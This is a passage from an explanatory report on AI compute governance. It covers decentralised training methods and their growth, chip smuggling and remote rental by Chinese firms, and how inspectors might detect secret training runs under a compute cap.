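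The copies of the model drift apart because each site trains on its own data for H steps. Averaging their changes therefore gives a slightly worse update than the sites would have found by working in step. This inefficiency grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase reduces effective compute by the same factor, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single data centre to train an equally good model.

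Memory is another constraint. Toth and Oprisa (2026) point out in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* that each site has to hold the whole model. (Their company is developing an alternative, which they have tried only on very small models.) Training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs more than a terabyte. That is most of the combined memory of eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, and far more than any home computer has. Participants can instead split the model so that each machine holds only some of its layers, but the machines then have to pass intermediate results to each other at every step.

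### Newer versions

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic between sites, but they still send what remains all at once. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into pieces and exchanges them at different times while training continues. With each exchanged number shortened to 4 bits, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. China Mobile and the start-up Zero Gravity Labs developed another variant, DiLoCoX, the same year. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, quotes its developers as saying that it can train a 107-billion-parameter model over links of one gigabit per second, 357 times faster than ordinary training over the same links.

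Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest one. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes this wait. A central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready, and a site that breaks down rejoins later. The team used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of two to five gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Models trained the two ways scored almost the same on standard tests, at 64.1 and 64.4 per cent.

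### What pooled machines have trained

The largest published model trained over the internet is Covenant-72B, which the start-up Covenant AI described in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, so training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable machines could join or leave during the run. According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 parameters, a participant sent only the 64 largest changes and carried the rest over to the next round. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Together, the compression and the 30-step interval cut traffic about 4,400-fold.

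The resulting model was respectable but dated. Lidin and colleagues compared it with Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released almost three years earlier and trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did slightly better on a broad knowledge test (67.1 per cent against 65.6) and worse on some others, such as a test of everyday reasoning (80.6 against 84.3).

No one seems to have published a larger internet run since. *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, reports a much smaller July run with a more radical design, which split an 8.6-billion-parameter model across machines so that no contributor had to hold all of it. About 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained it for 40 days at 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional cluster.

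A small number of ordinary racks can do far more. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a mixture-of-experts model on donated chips. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The project planned to finish in about three months on eleven Nvidia racks, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Eleven such racks contain 792 chips.

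| Model | Machines | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | Mostly home computers | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.05 |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Up to 112 H100s on several continents | 6 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | Groups of 8 or more B200s, over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Marin 535B, 2026 (planned) | 11 racks | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | One company's cluster | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 |
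| Grok 4, 2025 (Epoch AI's estimate) | One company's data centre | 5 × 10^26 | About 1,000 |

Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the compute at which the EU's duties begin. Even MIRI's draft treaty, which sets the strictest limit anyone has proposed in detail, would have allowed the run with prior approval.

### Whether the gap will close

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs had grown fivefold. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower. At twentyfold a year, a successor to Covenant-72B using about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP should have appeared by December 2026. One may be in progress, since these runs take months.

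Epoch AI doubts that bandwidth will be the obstacle, because developers haven't yet combined all the ways of saving it. It is less sure that volunteers can gather enough chips. The most powerful volunteer project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research and peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a network could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, roughly the amount used to train the leading models of 2023 and 2024. Kryś and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on this comparison, because protein simulation is very different from AI training. When paid to do so, people have installed equipment worth about $30 billion for the Bitcoin network. The same money spent on AI chips would support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

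Based on these precedents, Epoch AI estimates that today's networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their present size. It still expects that no training run over the internet will catch up with the frontier this decade. But a network no larger than Folding@home could exceed the EU's threshold, and Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit how large a model regulators can control if they rely on finding large data centres.

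### Company networks and volunteer networks

Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to treat distributed training, which uses one company's sites, separately from decentralised training, which uses machines from many owners. The two use mostly the same algorithms but pose quite different problems for regulators. Epoch AI calls both "decentralized".

Kryś and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI have already trained frontier models, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5, across several data centres, although neither company said how far apart the centres were. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. The run would need 10 gigawatts of electricity, more than any single American power plant can supply. Epoch AI's plan would therefore spread it over 23 sites in the eastern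 United States, each near a gas plant with spare capacity, and connect them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable.

With cables that good, the sites wouldn't need DiLoCo. They would process a batch in about 5 seconds and exchange updates in less than a quarter of a second, so training would take at most 5 per cent longer than in one place. The signal needs only 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres. Most of the remaining exchange time would go to sending updates for Epoch AI's hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model, at 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

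Such a network would link large data centres rather than replace them, and it would be hard to miss. Its smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, enough for about 240,000 American households by the conversion Kryś and colleagues use. One company would own every site, so a regulator would know which company to question and could order it to stop. But inspectors would have more buildings to visit, and if some were abroad, no single government could visit them all.

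Epoch AI expected companies to prefer a single campus for as long as they could get enough power there, because every extra site means more permits and more things that can fail. Meta has done roughly that so far. Its Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, uses miles of fibre to join hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings into one machine. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained its Muse Wonder models there and plans to expand the cluster to about a million chips. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that three other companies, Google, Cisco and Marvell, are working on networks that join data centres in different regions.

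Kryś and colleagues worry more about decentralised training, because it could leave nobody to hold responsible. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the machines check each other's work and reorganise themselves when one drops out, so a government that shut down some of them would not stop the training run. People could also run trained models on such a network. As of mid-2025, however, no training system was fully decentralised.

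Covenant-72B hadn't reached that point either. A validator program tested participants' updates each round and chose which to include, and participants exchanged the updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company. A government that wanted to stop the run could have started with Covenant AI or Cloudflare. The run was also public. It depended on attracting strangers, and Covenant AI published the model at several stages of training. Projects like this could become hard to stop, even though a regulator can easily notice them.

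Some developers that promote decentralised training don't rely on it for their largest models. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, but used a conventional cluster for the later, larger INTELLECT-3. For INTELLECT-2, which came between them, it used more than 800 machines around the world to train an existing model on reasoning problems. This stage is easier to spread out than pre-training because most of the work is generating attempted answers, which each machine can do alone. In one later set of tests, INTELLECT-2 seemed slightly worse than the model it was built from, though Kryś and colleagues couldn't tell whether decentralisation was the cause.

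### Power, not regulation

For the largest developers, the main reason to use several sites is electricity. Epoch AI notes that American utilities can take more than four and a half years to process a request to connect 200 megawatts or more. They also hesitate to build power lines for a single customer that might go bankrupt. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Google has other reasons too. Douillard writes that Decoupled DiLoCo can use idle chips wherever they are, combine old chips with new ones, and keep going when some fail.

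The start-ups that pool machines instead want to train open models that the largest companies don't control, and they had raised about $145 million for this by mid-2025.

None of these reasons depends on a compute limit. Google had no chip shortage comparable to China's when its researchers invented DiLoCo, and Covenant AI's run was far below every legal threshold. Regulation does give Chinese developers a reason to pursue this research, and it may have contributed to China Mobile's work on DiLoCoX. But there is little evidence that restriction has sped up the research, since unrestricted developers did most of it.

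Reporting thresholds are unlikely to give companies much more reason to disperse training, since splitting up a run to stay below the threshold would probably cost more than filing a report. Under a strict cap, however, dispersal might be the only way to train a large model. Rahman (2026) modelled this situation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found evasion feasible, but at a cost penalty that rises steeply with scale. A cap should therefore work better against frontier-sized runs than against small ones, which is a weakness if fairly small models could be dangerous.

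Spreading out a training run also doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and usually increases it. Kryś and colleagues conclude that export controls will therefore stay relevant. They suggest focusing the controls more on memory and on the links inside a server, because DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites but the chips within each site still need fast connections.

### Limiting the links between chips

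An international agreement might let companies run existing models but forbid them to train new ones. Inspectors would then need to tell the two activities apart without reading a company's data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a proposal to do this by limiting the traffic between groups of chips. Groups that train a model together have to exchange updates, whereas groups that answer users' questions barely need to communicate. For a model the size of DeepSeek's R1, they estimate that groups need to exchange about 100 billion bytes per second to train the model and about a million to answer questions.

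Their experiment used two servers, each with two of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images sent up to 700 kilobytes per second. They therefore proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second. When they switched to DiLoCo with H = 500, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which their monitor detected easily.

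Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the approach promising but list many reservations. Four chips are a poor model of a data centre. Their monitor was a program running on the owner's machines, so a dishonest owner could falsify its reports. A serious system would need tamper-resistant hardware. The limit also does not restrict training inside a single group of chips. It is unclear whether it would stop reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference and now accounts for much of what the best models can do.

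The tests covered only the basic version of DiLoCo, and newer versions send much less data. Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit, but image generation already comes within a third of it. They would probably have to set separate limits for different services, and would then need a way to check which service each group of chips was providing.

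## Smuggled chips, rented compute and secret projects

Limiting the traffic between chips works only if inspectors know where the chips are. US officials don't know where many of Nvidia's most powerful chips are, because smugglers have taken them to China. A company can hide how it got its chips without hiding what it does with them. Export controls have led to a lot of hidden hardware, but there is little sign so far that they have led anyone to hide the development of a model, which would be the more serious problem under a cap.

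### Estimates of smuggled chips

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from cases that prosecutors or journalists have uncovered. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, though the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate came from repeatedly simulating two routes. Shell companies re-export small batches, and cloud companies openly buy large numbers of chips and send some of them on. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s.

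Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the combined speed of that many H100s. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power, excluding what Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI reached this figure by averaging two estimates. One starts from alleged cases of diversion, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts down for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, and up for undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The estimates were 530,000 and 700,000.

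The two estimates agree fairly closely, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists discover about a quarter of smuggling, partly because that is the rate for tax evasion. If they discovered 10 per cent, the 282,000 would imply a total of 2.8 million before other adjustments, and if they discovered 80 per cent, about 350,000. Two cases, involving the companies Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000, so the estimate is sensitive to what courts and investigators conclude about them.

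SemiAnalysis published a larger figure in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (November 2026). It reported that the restricted Nvidia chips in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, not counting the H20 and other chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The figure comes from a commercial database that tracks AI chips from the factory to their destination, and outsiders can't check most of its data.

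Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the 1.5 gigawatts into a number of chips by assuming one kilowatt per chip. With servers and cooling included, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts and the newer B200 about 2, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 B200s. A B200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the range is about 1.1 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents. That is well above Epoch AI's central estimate, but SemiAnalysis's estimate covers almost another year of shipments.

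*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) sets out some of SemiAnalysis's public evidence of smuggling. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it first ships them, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. But servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of a server full of AI chips. *No Red Flags* puts the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At about $31,000 per chip, the price in the Super Micro case, that would buy about 350,000 chips. A high price is good evidence that a server contains AI chips, but it doesn't show which chips or whether the exporter had a licence.

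| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Press reports and online listings |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Alleged cases and number of dealers |
| SemiAnalysis | To November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | None given | Private database and trade statistics |

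### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Court cases give firmer evidence, but about far fewer chips. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s that, according to a plea deal in one case, are believed to have reached China. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors in Florida accused two men of using a fake property company to send 400 older A100s to China, and alleged that investigators had stopped two further shipments. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company. The US Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). A court has yet to consider these accusations.

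The largest case involves Super Micro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others over a scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, although it alleges that most of the rest did too. One defendant, a former contractor, pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and the third man is a fugitive. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals".

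Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains why the orders in that case should have looked odd. The servers reportedly went to a little-known Bangkok firm and would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, bought Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In November 2023 its ownership passed to a new Singapore company, three weeks after the United States extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere. McGuire notes that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner four days after the transfer. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

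By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more. Nvidia looked for them at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all the others by visiting more warehouses, but it didn't say how many chips were there. Grunewald adds that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's database entry for Megaspeed consists entirely of the 50,000 chips Nvidia couldn't find at first, so if Nvidia is right, the total for the alleged cases falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

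US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026). McGuire says Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore police found no offence, although they warned Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, and barred her from returning. In late November 2026 the US blacklisted Megaspeed and its customer Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never broke US export rules, according to InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026).

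There is some evidence of chips inside China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Shao is at large, and prosecutors haven't charged Megaspeed.

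Megaspeed's purchases and rental business are well documented, but its role in moving chips into China is still only alleged. The new indictment also complicates Epoch AI's total, which treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate and would count servers twice if they were in both.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

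NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the testimony as Huang's first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of it. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

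Huang was less forthcoming about quantities. House committees had questioned him privately for more than 11 hours two days earlier. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. McGuire considers the number of diverted chips the most important thing the hearings could have established, but they didn't. Huang's admission is still useful evidence because it was against his company's interest. It is now hard to argue that smuggling is a myth, but the admission doesn't show whether the number is closer to 290,000 H100-equivalents or 1.6 million.

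Nvidia has since delayed a quarterly report while it looks into possible export violations, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Nvidia's review may produce a better number.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies also use American chips that never enter China. Until November 2026, they could generally rent these chips abroad legally if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) indicates the scale with a Reuters report on 110 entries in Megaspeed's internal records, totalling about $13.3 billion. That total overstates the business because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. Reuters also couldn't confirm which deals went ahead.

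One agreement with Apex was for 44,820 petaflops, or 44.8 million trillion operations per second. If those are 4-bit operations, the total processing performance is about 179 million, which is 15 times the level that now requires a licence. If they are 16-bit operations, it is 60 times that level.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that rentals from American cloud companies could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60 per cent. China was on course to own less than 5 per cent as much compute as the United States in 2026. At exactly 5 per cent, renting 3 per cent of America's compute would raise China's supply by 60 per cent. Only the cloud companies could say what share China actually rents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total, including rented capacity, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, most of it either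 domestic or rented. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

Rented chips are much easier to monitor than smuggled ones, though the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained about both together at the Senate hearing. A rented chip sits in a commercial data centre whose owner has contracts, bills and a known address. A government with authority over the owner can demand to know who uses the chip, or cut the customer off. It would have to find a smuggled chip before it could do either.

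The November 2026 rule on remote access could therefore make Chinese AI development less visible if customers turn to smugglers, or smaller if they can't replace the compute they lose. It is too early to tell which will happen, but the first reactions suggest a loss of capacity. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

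They also point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, much as the Carnegie Endowment had warned. American officials could at least inspect those data centres more easily than ones in other countries.

Smuggling was substantial after an earlier restriction, though. In April 2025 the United States stopped unlicensed sales of the H20, and the Financial Times found that over $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled into China between then and July. That was about a fifth of the $4.6 billion of H20s Nvidia had sold in the quarter before, but the difference in computing power was much smaller. By Epoch AI's figures, the smuggled chips were equal to about 44,000 H100s, and $4.6 billion of H20s to about 56,000.

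Smugglers mostly carried B200s, which do far more arithmetic per dollar than the H20. The Alchian–Allen effect predicts this shift toward stronger chips, but buyers would have wanted the newest chip anyway. Comparing smuggled compute with the compute lost to the H20 ban also exaggerates how much of the loss smuggling made up, because some of the smuggling would have happened without the ban and the H20's fast memory made it better at inference than its arithmetic speed suggests. Even so, closing a legal route can leave buyers with fewer but stronger chips that no official has recorded.

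### Hidden hardware and published models

Public records show very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from open sources, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, about 0.5 per cent of the amount alleged in the Super Micro case.

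Models trained on restricted hardware are much easier to see than the hardware itself. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that describe Moonshot AI renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, had acquired them from a company owned by an online liquor shop. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, the origin of the chips was well hidden, but anyone can use the company's Kimi models, and their size and test scores are public. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips.

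Chinese developers have little reason to hide the models themselves. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so a laboratory needs to conceal only where it got them, and only from foreigners. Publishing its models also helps it attract customers, recruits and investors. Export controls are a poor guide to whether developers would hide their models under a compute cap, because a published model would then be proof of the offence.

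When chips are smuggled, outsiders can't estimate how much compute went into a model or find the chips later. American officials knew roughly how many H20 chips there were when Nvidia sold them legally, but they have no such count for smuggled chips.

The missing number would matter a great deal if governments later agreed on a cap. If Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents were in one cluster and ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than five days. They are scattered among many owners, but a government that wanted a secret reserve could start with chips that no foreign inspector has listed. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls make a future agreement easier to verify by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, but smuggling undoes part of that advantage.

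### Who would train in secret under a cap

No government has tried a compute cap, so claims about secret training under one are predictions. The most likely violators are those who could gain from a model they can't admit to having.

A state is best placed to run a secret AI project because it can supply its own electricity, order companies to cooperate, punish leaks and refuse inspections. It can also use the model for code-breaking or weapons research without selling access to it. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart design their proposals mainly against well-resourced states. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a large state project can stay mostly hidden for years, though it did not need scarce imported chips.

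Secret development is harder for a company than for a state, because a company must hide the project from its own government and usually has to sell something. Customers would soon notice a model better than the cap allowed. The company could use the model only internally, for work such as trading or research, or claim that an improved product came from better methods. If its government quietly approved, the company would be in much the same position as a state project.

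Criminal groups seem the least likely to train a frontier model. A training run just over the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would cost only about a million dollars, which many of them could afford, but they would also need skilled engineers and good data. Downloading or stealing an existing model is far easier. A strict cap might make them more likely to train their own if it also removed capable models from circulation, or if AI systems could do the engineering.

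### How inspectors could find a hidden site

A large training site is easy to spot mainly because it uses so much electricity. The table shows how many H200s a 100-day training run needs if the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed, and how much power they would draw at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H200s | Power | American homes using as much |
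|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 32,000 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 3,200 |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 320 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 40 kilowatts | 32 |

A new 40-megawatt site needs large cooling equipment and either a substation or its own generators. Commercial satellites can photograph these during construction. But the pictures don't show what the computers are doing, and many ordinary data centres are just as big. A government could also put the chips inside an existing factory that already uses a lot of power. A 0.4-megawatt site may have nothing unusual to photograph.

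Better methods make this worse over time, since a threefold yearly gain in efficiency moves a given ability down one row of the table about every two years. Finishing in ten days takes ten times as many chips, so a developer in a hurry would move up the table. A developer could also hide the work by spreading it across several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with 5,000 chips each, which would each draw about 7 megawatts, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

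Procurement can reveal a project even when its building doesn't. The Bangkok firm's orders were suspicious when compared with Thailand's electricity capacity, and SemiAnalysis noticed missing chips by comparing two countries' trade statistics. These methods work best for large purchases made after monitoring begins, and would be much less useful against a project that uses chips smuggled years earlier. Epoch AI points out that journalists could find dealers because they were advertising for customers. A secret project has nothing to advertise, so journalists couldn't find it that way.

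Violators could instead use declared data centres and lie about the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting" to catch this. The owner records every job, inspectors verify as many as they can, and the owner passes if the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A data centre with 10,000 H200s has 24 million chip-hours over 100 days, and a 10^25 FLOP run takes about 7 million, so inspectors would have to verify at least 71 per cent of the work to rule out such a run. For a 10^24 FLOP run, they would have to verify 97 per cent. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to verify jobs without seeing the code, because violators would disguise forbidden jobs.

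They are more confident about interviews and rewards for whistleblowers, which already work in other fields. CNAS would copy an American programme for securities fraud that has helped to collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If, for illustration, each person had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the probability of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent with a staff of 200 and 18 per cent with a staff of 20. A state that screens its staff and watches their families could make each person's chance of reporting much lower. Whistleblowing is least likely to expose small projects, which are also the hardest to see from outside.
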